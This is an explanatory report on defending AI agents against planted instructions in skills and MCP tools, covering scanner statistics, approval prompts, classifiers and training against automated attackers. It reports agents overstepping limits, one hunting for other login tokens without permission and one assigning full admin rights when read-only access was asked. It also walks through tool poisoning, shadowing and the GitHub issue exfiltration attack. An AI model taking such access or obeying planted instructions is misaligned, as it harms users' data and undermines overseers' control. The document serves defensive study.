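SkillDetonate caught 97 percent of synthetic attacks and 87 percent of 622 real ones. It raised three false alarms on 150 harmless samples, a rate of about 2 percent. Those samples appear to be 50 skills in three versions each. Even if all 150 were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 5.7 percent.

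The real attacks came from Guo and colleagues' collection of 703, excluding 81 whose effects the researchers could not reproduce in their Linux sandbox. If those 81 were counted as misses, SkillDetonate's detection rate would be 77 percent.

In most of the misses, the agent read the harmful instruction but did not carry it out, so there was no harmful behaviour to record. Another agent, or the same one on another day, might carry it out. Sometimes the attacker's server had gone offline, or the skill needed an account that the sandbox lacked. A skill can also withhold its harmful behaviour when it detects a sandbox, as some ordinary malware does.

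Other skills could pass even if the agent followed every instruction. A trial run before AIR changed its page would have found nothing. The referral-link skill would probably pass at any time, because it did not take secrets or alter protected files.

### Why most alarms can be false

A scanner with these rates can still raise more false alarms than true ones, because most skills are harmless. Suppose that a registry has 10,000 skills and that 1 percent, or 100, are malicious. The 1 percent is an assumption made for the arithmetic. A scanner that detects 97 percent of malicious skills and wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless ones would flag

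- 0.97 × 100 = 97 malicious skills, and
- 0.02 × 9,900 = 198 harmless skills.

Only 97 of the 295 alarms, or 33 percent, would be correct. In general, if *p* is the share of skills that are malicious, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The result depends heavily on *p*, the share of skills that are malicious, and the surveys of skill registries give different values for it. The table uses SkillDetonate's rates throughout and varies only *p*.

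| Share of skills that are malicious | Malicious skills flagged, out of 10,000 skills | Harmless skills flagged | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16%, as in *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 16 | 200 | 7% |
| 1%, assumed | 97 | 198 | 33% |
| 1.9%, as in Snyk's confirmed cases | 184 | 196 | 48% |
| 11.9%, as Koi found during ClawHavoc | 1,154 | 176 | 87% |

The second row would barely change with the 87 percent detection rate for real attacks, and 31 percent of alarms would be correct. The false alarm rate matters much more. Among 10,000 skills at 1 percent prevalence, the Sentry scanner's rates from MalSkillBench would produce 98 correct alarms and 2,319 false ones, so only 4 percent of alarms would be correct. VirusTotal's rates would produce 22 correct alarms and 10 false ones, but 78 malicious skills would go unflagged.

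A small company test, whose results nobody else has checked, shows the same problem in practice. Alfred and Bob (2026), in *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, ran NVIDIA's scanner SkillSpector, without its optional language model, on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files. They read all 276 findings that the scanner rated high or critical and found nothing malicious. Seven pointed to real issues, and the other 269 were false alarms, some caused by text that warned agents about prompt injection. The scanner also blocked nine of ten malicious skills they planted as a test.

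Scanning is still worthwhile when most alarms are false, provided someone reviews them. In the example with 1 percent prevalence, it reduces the number of skills that need a closer look from 10,000 to 295. Three malicious skills remain among the 9,705 it did not flag, or 13 among 9,715 at the lower detection rate. But if a registry automatically blocked every flagged skill, two of every three skills it blocked would be harmless.

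### Safeguards after the first check

Version pinning keeps an agent on the version of a skill that somebody reviewed. Ji and colleagues suggest that the agent's software record a fingerprint of the reviewed files and check the files against it before each run. This would catch the later, harmful version on skills.sh, because its fingerprint would not match. It would not have stopped AIR, whose skill file stayed the same while the linked page changed. Pinning also breaks skills that update themselves and delays security fixes until someone approves the new version.

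A digital signature lets users check which publisher's key signed a skill and whether anyone altered the skill before it reached them. It can also expose a lookalike if they know which publisher to expect. But it doesn't show that the publisher is honest. The skills.sh attackers could have signed both the harmless and the harmful version with the same key.

Repeat scans can catch a harmful update made after approval, but only at the next scan. A daily schedule leaves users exposed for up to a day, and for much longer if the scanner doesn't detect the attack. To catch a change like AIR's, the scanner would also have to check the linked page each time. Daily trial runs would take a lot of computing power. SkillDetonate needs about 153 seconds per skill, so covering 64,000 skills every day would keep about 113 sandboxes running around the clock. Rescanning a registry also does nothing about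 copies that people have already installed.

A ban on remotely loaded instructions would close the gap AIR used. A skill would have to include every instruction the agent is supposed to follow, so reviewers could read them all and pinning would cover them. The ban would also have stopped the referral-link skill from loading a new product list from its publisher's server.

Such a ban is hard to enforce without blocking useful skills, since many exist to fetch outside content. A registry can reject a skill that tells the agent to obey an outside page, but an agent that opens a page only for facts may still follow an instruction it finds there.

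Unit 42 recommends monitoring a skill's network connections after installation and comparing them with its documentation. This can expose a skill that contacts an undisclosed server. It would have helped less with AIR's skill, which openly listed the address as a link to documentation.

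## How do tool permissions turn a planted instruction into damage?

A model only produces text, so a planted instruction does its damage through the agent's tools. An emailed instruction to pay a false invoice has no effect if the agent can only look up the weather. Planted instructions can also arrive through a tool, because the model reads the tool author's description and the results the tool returns.

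### How an agent learns about a tool

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the protocol's current specification, sets out how an agent discovers and uses a tool on an MCP server:

1. The agent's software, called the client, asks the server for a list of its tools.
2. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and the parameters, which are the values the tool accepts. A weather tool might have one parameter, for the city.
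3. The client passes this list to the model, which reads it alongside the user's request.
4. When the model requests a tool, the client passes the call to the server, which performs the operation and returns the result.

A tool needs somebody's authority to carry out an operation. For an online service, the user typically logs in once and approves a token, a string of characters that the service accepts as proof of permission. Each token has scopes, which are permissions such as reading files or sending mail. The requests then reach the service from the user's account, with nothing to show whose text prompted them. A server that runs on the user's computer has the same privileges as the client, according to Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, so it may be able to read all of the user's files.

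This arrangement has four separate weaknesses:

- **Hostile descriptions.** The author of an MCP server can plant an instruction in a tool's description.
- **Hostile results.** An honest tool can return text that an outsider wrote, such as a web page or a bug report.
- **Unsafe combinations.** Tools that are safe separately can allow theft when one agent has them all.
- **Broad credentials.** A token can permit far more than the user's task requires.

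Hostile descriptions and results get the planted instruction to the model. Unsafe combinations and broad credentials determine how much harm it can do there.

### Tool poisoning

In its *MCP Security Notification* of 1 April 2025, the Zurich security company Invariant Labs described an attack that puts instructions in a tool's description, which it called tool poisoning. Its researchers wrote an MCP server and connected it to Cursor, a popular coding agent. The server offered a tool that added two numbers and had an extra parameter for a side note. In the tool's description, the researchers instructed the model to fill the side note with the contents of two files and not to mention this to the user. One file held the settings for the user's other MCP servers, which can include login details. The other held a private key for logging in to remote computers. When the user asked for a sum, Cursor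 read both files and sent their contents to the server.

The malicious server had no access to those files. Cursor opened them with its own permission to read the user's disk and sent their contents out in the side note. A tool that needs no permissions can therefore be as dangerous as one with many, if the agent has other tools.

Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog showed a simplified version that left out the stolen key, even when expanded. The user was therefore approving what looked like a call to add numbers.

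In another experiment, the researchers also connected a trusted server for sending email. The adding tool's description included a false rule that all email had to go to a certain address. When the user asked for an email to a named recipient, the agent used the trusted tool to send it to the researchers instead. Invariant Labs calls this shadowing. The agent did not have to use the malicious tool, so a list of the tools it used would have looked normal, and only the recipient's address revealed the attack.

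A server's operator can also change a description after the user has approved it, which Invariant Labs calls a rug pull. To prevent this, the company recommended pinning each description with a fingerprint, as with reviewed skills. It also recommended showing users the full descriptions and controlling how data moves between servers. A fingerprint doesn't help if the description was malicious from the start, and it doesn't cover the results a tool returns.

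Invariant Labs, which sold security software for agents, reported no success rate for these attacks and no victims. Its experiments show that the attacks worked on Cursor in spring 2025, but not how reliably.

### The GitHub case

The next demonstration, in Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), needed no hostile tool. It used GitHub's official MCP server and a demonstration account with one public repository and several private ones:

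1. The attacker opened an issue, which is a public bug report, on the public repository. Anyone on GitHub can do this. The issue contained instructions for an AI agent.
2. The user asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues in that repository.
3. The agent fetched the issues, and the planted instruction entered its context window.
4. The agent read the private repositories through the same connection.
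5. It put what it found into a pull request, a proposed change to the public repository that anyone could read.

The pull request revealed the names of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary. The agent could reach this private data because the server operated on the user's account, according to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*. The server worked as its developers intended, and Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching it.

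The company proposed a rule that limits an agent to one repository per session. The agent's software blocks any call that names a different repository from the one used earlier. In the demonstration, the agent would already have opened the public repository to read the issue, so the software would have blocked its first attempt to read a private one without having to recognise the attack. However, the rule also blocks legitimate work across several repositories, such as copying a fix from one project to another, and a hijacked agent could still do damage inside the repository it is allowed to use.

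### Three permissions and eight combinations

The GitHub server by itself supplied all three abilities needed for data theft: reading outside content, reading private data and sending information outward. In other cases, the abilities come from separate tools. An agent may have or lack each one, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations.

| Reads outside content | Reads private data | Sends outward | What an outsider's planted instruction can achieve |
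|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Nothing, because it does not reach the model |
| No | Yes | No | Nothing, for the same reason |
| No | No | Yes | Nothing, for the same reason |
| No | Yes | Yes | Nothing, though the agent may leak data by mistake |
| Yes | No | No | A false or misleading answer |
| Yes | Yes | No | A misleading answer, or private data shown only to the user |
| Yes | No | Yes | Spam or fraudulent messages in the user's name |
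| Yes | Yes | Yes | Theft of private data |

An outsider can steal data through an agent only if the agent can read text the outsider wrote, read private data and send data out, so removing any one of these three permissions prevents the theft. The relevant permissions are those of the whole session, since each can come from a different tool. For example, an agent might have one tool that reads customer reviews, one that reads payroll records and one that posts to a public website. An outsider would need all three tools to steal the payroll records.

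Model Context Protocol's maintainers (2026) make the same point in a March blog post, citing a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool for running code. The code tool was critical because an agent that can run any command can usually both read files and contact the internet. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* reports on a May 2026 paper by the vendor Noma Security, which found that a quarter of MCP servers expose agents to code execution.

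A tool's description is also outside content if a stranger wrote it, though this is easy to overlook. An agent with no web or email access is therefore exposed to outside content when its user connects a stranger's server. In the Cursor demonstration, the tool for adding numbers provided both the planted instruction and the channel for sending data out.

Deleting files requires fewer permissions than stealing data. An outsider can have files deleted if the agent has only access to outside content and the power to delete. Adding file deletion as a fourth permission doubles the number of combinations to 16, of which four allow this kind of deletion and two allow data theft. Willison therefore treats outside content plus any tool that acts for the user as a dangerous combination by itself. Fraud can work the same way if the agent has a payment tool, and it may require even less, as in Barracuda's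 invoice email example.

### What has changed in MCP

The original specification, Model Context Protocol (2024), defined a tool by its name, description and parameters. A March 2025 revision added optional annotations that let a server declare that a tool only reads data, may destroy something, is safe to call repeatedly, or deals with outside parties. If a server declares none of these, the client is supposed to assume the riskier case for each.

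A client can use annotations to decide when to ask the user for approval, but a malicious server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files. The specification therefore requires clients to distrust annotations unless they come from a trusted server. Annotations also describe one tool at a time, so they cannot show whether a session combines all three ingredients of theft.

In March 2026, five proposals for new annotations or related features were open, including labels for trust and for sensitive data. According to Model Context Protocol's maintainers, clients made little use of the existing annotations. No client showed them in approval prompts, and most clients trusted a server simply because the user had installed it. The closest feature in wide use was a read-only mode for GitHub's server, which about 17 percent of the server's users had turned on. An agent in that mode should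 be unable to open a pull request, which would have blocked the leak that Invariant Labs demonstrated unless the agent had another tool that could send the data out.

The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol mainly changed how clients and servers exchange messages, but some smaller changes tightened the handling of logins. The protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists a rule that a client must store credentials separately for each service that issues them and not use them with any other. This makes it harder for a malicious service to obtain a login meant for an honest one. The list doesn't mention signing tool descriptions or locking them after approval, and the specification still allows a server's tools to change over time.

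The current specification addresses the flaw in Cursor's dialog. It recommends that clients show users the values in a call before sending it, to prevent data theft, and that a person always be able to refuse a call. But developers can ignore these recommendations and still comply with the protocol. Servers, by contrast, must clean up the results they return. That requirement does little to stop an attacker who runs a server, and even a legitimate server can't reliably detect which sentence in a bug report is an attack.

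### What Ox Security's survey counted

A survey by the vendor Ox Security suggests that attackers now often use instructions to do what previously required code. Between July and October 2026, Ox analysed 542,207 open-source components: MCP servers, skills, and packages from npm and PyPI, the main registries for JavaScript and Python code. The percentages in Infosecurity Magazine's account of the survey do not all refer to the same group.

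| Finding | Share | Group it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| MCP servers with prompt injection or tool poisoning | 22% | Flagged MCP servers |
| MCP servers that run code when installed or imported | 16% | Flagged MCP servers |
| Skills with prompt injection or tool poisoning | 26% | Apparently flagged skills |
| Skills that run code when installed or imported | 0% | Apparently flagged skills |
| Instructions for agents to send data out | 44% | Apparently flagged skills |
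| MCP servers with an identifiable source owner | 70% | MCP servers, without saying whether all or only flagged ones |
| MCP servers running on the publisher's own machines | 67% | MCP servers, without saying whether all or only flagged ones |
| Malicious in the first version Ox saw | 82% | Necessarily malicious components, probably MCP servers |

The first figure, 22 percent, is the hostile share of the servers Ox flagged, not of all MCP servers. The article does not say how many servers Ox flagged, so readers cannot calculate the overall share. If Ox had flagged one server in a hundred, for example, the 22 percent would be about two in every thousand MCP servers.

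The comparison between instructions and code is also limited, because Ox's measure of code covers only programs that run at installation or import. Installing a skill doesn't normally run anything; its scripts run later, when an agent uses them. A figure of zero is therefore unsurprising and doesn't show that skills contain no malicious code.

Two other vendors' counts depend heavily on the method used. Island found signs of manipulation in about 3.3 percent of the server builds in its sample. It advises treating this as an order of magnitude, because the total includes judgements about whether a description is manipulative or merely persuasive. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* looked for accidental vulnerabilities in MCP servers, not planted instructions. An AI agent first flagged 17,558, and a second pass kept just over 15,000. Trend Micro then gave a random sample of 2,287 to a different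 model, which accepted 438, or 19 percent. The number of flagged items in any such survey may fall just as much on review.

Even honest MCP servers can be hard to verify. Ox could identify an owner for 70 percent of MCP servers, compared with 93 percent of npm packages. When a server runs on its publisher's own machines, as 67 percent did, outsiders cannot check that the running code matches the published code. The publisher can also change the code without giving users anything new to scan. Comparing each new version with an earlier clean one would not have exposed the 82 percent of malicious components that were already hostile in the first version Ox saw.

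### What narrow, short-lived credentials remove

Users often can't verify a server, but they can limit what it can do with their accounts. A narrow credential limits the damage even when the agent obeys the planted instruction, because the service refuses requests the credential doesn't cover. If the user in the GitHub case had supplied a token valid only for the public repository, GitHub would have rejected the agent's attempt to read the private ones. The agent could still have filled the public repository with nonsense, but it would have had no private data to publish there.

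Short token lifetimes address a different problem, the theft of credentials. A stolen token usually keeps working after its owner logs out or changes their password. FlowHunt's *MCP Authentication and Authorization* points out that a token that lasts 24 hours can give a thief a full day of access, while one that lasts five minutes gives at most five minutes. Short lifetimes would have made any tokens in the settings file that Cursor leaked less useful to a thief. They would have made little difference in the GitHub case, because the agent did the damage during the session with a valid credential. Client software also commonly renews a short-lived token for as long as the task continues.

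Credentials can be hard to keep narrow. Model Context Protocol's security guidance recommends that a client start with a few low-risk scopes. When the agent attempts something more sensitive, the server refuses and names the additional scope required, and the client asks the user to grant it. But if the server's first reply does not specify any scopes, the guidance has the client request every scope the server advertises. The guidance also lists advertising every possible scope as a common mistake. If a server makes that mistake and specifies no scopes in its first reply, a client following the guidance can request full access at the start, and the only remaining check is whether the user reads the consent screen.

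Scopes also tend to accumulate. Under the guidance, a client that requests a new scope should request its old ones again, to keep the user from losing access. So an agent that needed to delete a file on Monday may still be able to delete files when it reads a hostile web page on Friday.

A narrow credential may not limit an agent that can also reach a broader one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident from the company's internal log in which an agent hit a login error partway through a task. It then searched the computer's settings for other tokens it could use, without asking for permission. Nobody had attacked this agent, but a planted instruction could direct one to do the same. In another case, Anthropic staff asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the account.

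Even the narrowest scope covers both good and bad uses of an action. An agent that answers customers' email must be able to send email, so its token permits a message to an attacker as well as a reply to a customer. In Mellafe Zuvic's payout example, too, nothing checks the individual call.

### Do people read approval prompts?

An approval prompt is meant to supply that missing check by asking the user about each action. In the GitHub case, Claude Desktop asked the user to confirm every tool call by default. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* notes that careful developers could have avoided the leak this way, but that the researchers suspected that many users chose "always allow".

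Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how users respond to permission prompts. Its coding agent, Claude Code, traditionally asked before running commands or changing files, and in March 2026 the company reported that users accepted 93 percent of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from August, gives a figure of 97 percent. Anthropic does not explain the difference, which may reflect a change in how it counted.

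A high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading, because most of the commands are harmless and an attentive user would approve nearly all of them. Anthropic points out that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude proposes, which suggests that they do read some requests. But people may reject a plan because they want the work done differently, not because they see a danger.

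A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. Testers stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This decline is consistent with people getting used to approving.

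The testers were not working on their own projects, and some may have cared less about the consequences than they would at home or at work. The 13.6 percent figure could therefore be too low for ordinary users. Reduced concern is a weaker explanation for the decline within a session, because the stakes were artificial throughout.

An attack that takes several steps gives the user several chances to stop it. If a user refuses each harmful request with probability *q*, and the decisions are independent, the user approves all *m* harmful steps with probability (1 − *q*)<sup>*m*</sup>. For a three-step attack, that is 0.864<sup>3</sup>, or about 64.5 percent, when *q* is 13.6 percent, and about 86 percent when *q* is 5 percent. Real attacks may succeed more often, since someone who approves by habit will probably do so every time, and a request to read a repository looks much less alarming than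 the commands in the experiment.

Many users also turn the prompts off. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without asking. Most of these rules were very broad. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43 percent allowed programming languages such as Python, through which an agent can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks bypassed. The 97 percent approval rate covers only the prompts that still appeared, so it leaves out every action that ran without one.

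So some users approve nearly everything, and others are never asked for approval. In either case, an attacker doesn't need to turn approvals off the way AgentForger's prompt did.

### Why Anthropic automated some approvals

Anthropic gives this behaviour as its main reason for auto mode, in which software decides whether an action may go ahead. It says users tired of prompts could otherwise use a sandbox, which takes work to configure, or skip the checks entirely. There is also a commercial reason, since an agent that doesn't stop to ask can work for longer. Anthropic says business customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25 percent more pull requests. The company introduced auto mode as a preview on 24 March 2026, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and on 14 August began making it the default for new sessions on most non-enterprise plans.

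In auto mode, one program scans tool results for planted instructions and adds a warning if it finds any. Before a risky action runs, a classifier, which is itself a language model, decides whether the user authorised it. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tool results or the agent's explanations, so a planted instruction can't address it directly and a hijacked agent can't explain to it why an action should be allowed. The classifier doesn't check file reads, or file edits inside the project folder, so a hijacked agent could still insert harmful code there, which someone would have to find in review. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

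The classifier blocked 937 of the experiment's 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 percent. The testers had approved 800 of those, and they stopped only six commands that the classifier would have allowed. Using both would therefore have blocked 943 commands and let 110 through.

The classifier missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out and wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions. It did somewhat worse on real mistakes by Claude, missing 17 percent of 52 actions that Anthropic collected from its own employees' sessions and that went beyond what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a request to "clean up" a pull request does not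 clearly authorise overwriting its history.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work, and because a model graded the sessions.

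In a test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to exploit each of three recent Claude models in auto mode with planted instructions, and none succeeded. But when permission checks were bypassed, an average of only 0.09 percent of attacks on the same models succeeded, which would be about two in 2,160. That is too few to show how much protection auto mode adds. Trajectory Labs had also tuned the attacks on an older Claude model, so attacks designed for the newer ones might succeed more often.

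Nearly all of these results come from Anthropic or companies it hired. They support the limited conclusion that automatic approval does better than a person who has stopped reading, and much better than no check. Anthropic describes the 17 percent miss rate as arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

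## Can models be trained to ignore planted instructions?

Narrow permissions and approval checks limit the damage when a model requests something harmful. Developers also train models not to make such requests. According to OpenAI's and Anthropic's own figures, recent generations have become better at resisting planted instructions, but some attacks still succeed against the best models.

### Ranking the sources of instructions

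The basic method comes from OpenAI. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) compared the language models of the time to an operating system that runs every instruction with full privileges, so instructions on a stranger's web page could carry as much authority as the developer's. They proposed ranking instructions by source, with the developer's system message first, followed by the user's messages, the model's own output and, last, the results of tool calls.

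A lower-ranked instruction isn't automatically wrong. If a developer sets up a model as a car salesman and a customer asks it to speak Spanish, it should do so, because the request fits the developer's instructions. If the customer tells it to sell a car for one dollar, it should not. Wallace and colleagues used language models to generate training examples of both kinds:

1. For instructions that fit, they took a request such as a 20-line poem in Spanish, broke it into pieces and placed the pieces at different ranks. They trained the model to answer as if the whole request had come from the developer.
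2. For instructions that conflict, they trained the model to answer as though it had never seen the lower-ranked one, or to refuse if it could not otherwise proceed.
3. For web pages, they trained a second model to plant instructions in search results and rewarded it for confusing the target model. The target then learned to give the answer it would have given without the planted text.

They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples, partly by showing it correct answers and partly by rewarding better ones. Its defence against attempts to extract the system message improved by 63 percent. Its resistance to jailbreaks, in which users try to persuade a model to break its safety rules, improved by more than 30 percent, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. That suggests the model had learned something more general than a list of known attacks. However, it also sometimes ignored or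 refused harmless requests.

A model trained this way still depends on the software around it to label each piece of text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) calls correct labelling a security requirement, because the model gives more weight to whatever appears under a privileged label. Prefilled-prompt links get around the ranking because the software labels their text as the user's.

### Training against an automated attacker

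A model can learn to resist a fixed collection of attacks and still fall for new ones, so developers now generate attacks automatically during training. OpenAI described one such system for its browser agent in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a much larger one, a model that the company trained only to attack other models:

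1. The researchers build a scenario, such as an agent handling email, and specify what the attacker controls. It might be the body of one message, a banner on a web page or the output of a tool.
2. GPT-Red writes a planted instruction, sees how the defending model responds and tries again.
3. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works. The defending model earns one if it resists and also completes its original task, so refusing to do anything is not a winning strategy.
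4. Both models keep learning. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks.

OpenAI then used the finished attacker, GPT-Red, to generate planted instructions for training GPT-5.6. An early version of GPT-Red had discovered a type of attack that worked at least 95 percent of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the new family. When GPT-Red tried direct prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 0.05 percent of cases. The test scenarios were new to the model, but it had trained against the same attacker, so the figure may not hold for attackers that use different methods. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that GPT-Red is weak at attacks that unfold over several exchanges and limited in its use of instructions hidden in images. GPT-5.6 would have had less practice against both.

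### Classifiers that screen content

A developer can also add a separate classifier, a model that looks for planted instructions in incoming content or checks the agent's actions before they run. Claude Code's auto mode does both. A classifier can catch an attack that would have worked on the main model, and the developer can improve the classifier without retraining the main model.

Safeguards of this kind around the model can make a large difference, but only if they are good. In tests of browser agents, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker, which adjusts its attacks to what works, 100 attempts in each environment. Without safeguards, 8.0 percent of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. The company's older safeguards reduced this only to 7.6 percent, and its improved ones to 1.4 percent. VentureBeat reports that in a later browser test, 31.5 percent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded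 without safeguards and 0.5 percent with them. The two tests differed, so the higher figure without safeguards doesn't show that Opus 4.8 was the weaker model.

Classifiers make mistakes in both directions. One strict enough to catch EchoLeak's businesslike email would probably block more ordinary email too.

### What an attack success rate counts

An attack success rate can depend on how testers count successes and attempts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which participants made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634 of them for judging. Of those submissions, 8,648 counted as successful, which is 3.2 percent of attempts or 12.8 percent of submissions. The paper uses the lower figure, which leaves out any successful attempts that participants never submitted.

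Other tests report the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. This number is always at least as high as the rate per attempt when every scenario gets the same number of attempts, and it grows as the attacker gets more of them. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *k* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The chance of at least one success is

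1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

With *p* = 1 percent and *k* = 100, this is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63 percent. A defence that stops 99 percent of attempts is therefore more likely than not to fail at least once against an attacker who tries 100 times.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
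| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose an agent always fails in one scenario out of 100 and never in the other 99. An attacker's average success rate per attempt is 1 percent, and after 100 attempts at each scenario the attacker has still succeeded in only 1 percent of the scenarios. More generally, when some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, the formula overstates the share in which the attacker eventually succeeds.

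In tests of two Claude models, repeated attacks succeeded less often than they would have if each attempt were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security company Gray Swan in which strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with 100. Independent attempts would have succeeded about 38 percent of the time with ten and 99 percent with 100. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface without safeguards succeeded 17.8 percent of the time with one attempt and 78.6 percent within 200, though independence would have made success within 200 virtually certain. With safeguards, the rate within 200 attempts was 57.1 percent. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts against the same model succeeded.

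Dependence can also help the attacker. Someone who sees how the agent responded can revise the next attempt. If this makes later attempts more likely to succeed than the first, the formula understates the danger.

### Results for current models

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both released in September 2026, are among the strongest models on sale. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the model matched or outperformed its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, on every prompt injection test the company reports. However, Anthropic also says Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions.

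OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the failure rate against indirect injection fell from 3.77 to 0.21 percent of queries in the company's automated tests with GPT-Red. On a set of 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan, at least one of 15 attempts succeeded in an estimated 8.5 percent of cases.

In another test, OpenAI placed its agents in a simulated browser containing a message board with instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Astra engaged with the board in 27 percent of runs but never followed the instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52 percent. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52 percent doesn't estimate how often Sol would follow such instructions in normal use.

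The table collects the main results with their conditions. Only figures within the same row can be compared, because they come from the same test.

| Test | Conditions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red, reported by OpenAI | Automated attacker, indirect injection, per query | GPT-6 Astra 0.21%, down from 3.77% |
| Gray Swan attacks, reported by OpenAI | 1,810 selected attacks, safeguards on for Astra, 15 attempts | GPT-6 Astra 8.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 27.0% |
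| Gray Swan benchmark, Opus 5 comparison | 15 attempts | Claude Opus 5 2.0%, Claude Opus 4.8 5.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% |
| Browser agent, reported by Anthropic | 129 scenarios, in Anthropic's own software | Claude Opus 5 0% |
| Public competition, reported by Dziemian and colleagues | People attacking 13 models, per attempt | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) to 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

Rates from different rows can't be compared directly. The second row and the third, which comes from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), both describe Gray Swan tests with 15 attempts, but GPT-5.6 Sol's rate is 20.0 percent in one and 27.0 percent in the other. The choice of attacks or the model's settings must have differed. The rates of 2.0 percent for Opus 5 and 8.5 percent for Astra therefore don't show that Opus 5 is four times as resistant.

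The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites Anthropic's system card, which reports no failures for Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. This result also needs some caution. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of everything a browser agent meets, the result would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2 percent.

### What the competitions found

Most of these figures come from the models' developers. Dziemian and colleagues describe a competition with wider participation, which Gray Swan ran with the UK's AI Security Institute and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In it, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper, so it was not independent of the industry, but the participants did not know which model they were attacking.

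Participants tried to make an agent do something harmful in 41 scenarios involving office tools, code or a graphical interface. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final answer also gave the user no sign of it. Each of the 13 models had at least some attacks succeed against it. The number of successes on each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so participants did not run out of attacks that worked.

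The competition's results may understate how vulnerable the models are in a single turn. The researchers call them an upper bound because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, while real attackers usually know less. But the rules excluded attacks that worked without staying hidden, and a better attacker can do more. In OpenAI's replica of the competition, GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human participants.

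*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models. Indirect attacks, delivered through tool results, succeeded 27.1 percent of the time, compared with 5.7 percent for direct attacks in the user's own messages. Those models are now old and the scenarios were different, so the fall to single-digit rates in the later competition does not measure progress.

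### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Tests with a fixed set of attacks have poorly predicted how well a defence holds up against someone trying to break it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. They adapted their attacks to each defence, using substantial computing power and people in an online competition. These attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, although most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

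The gap between fixed and adapted attacks was especially large for two defences that rely on the wording or arrangement of the prompt. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time, and adapted ones more than 95 percent. The 12 defences also included models trained to resist attacks.

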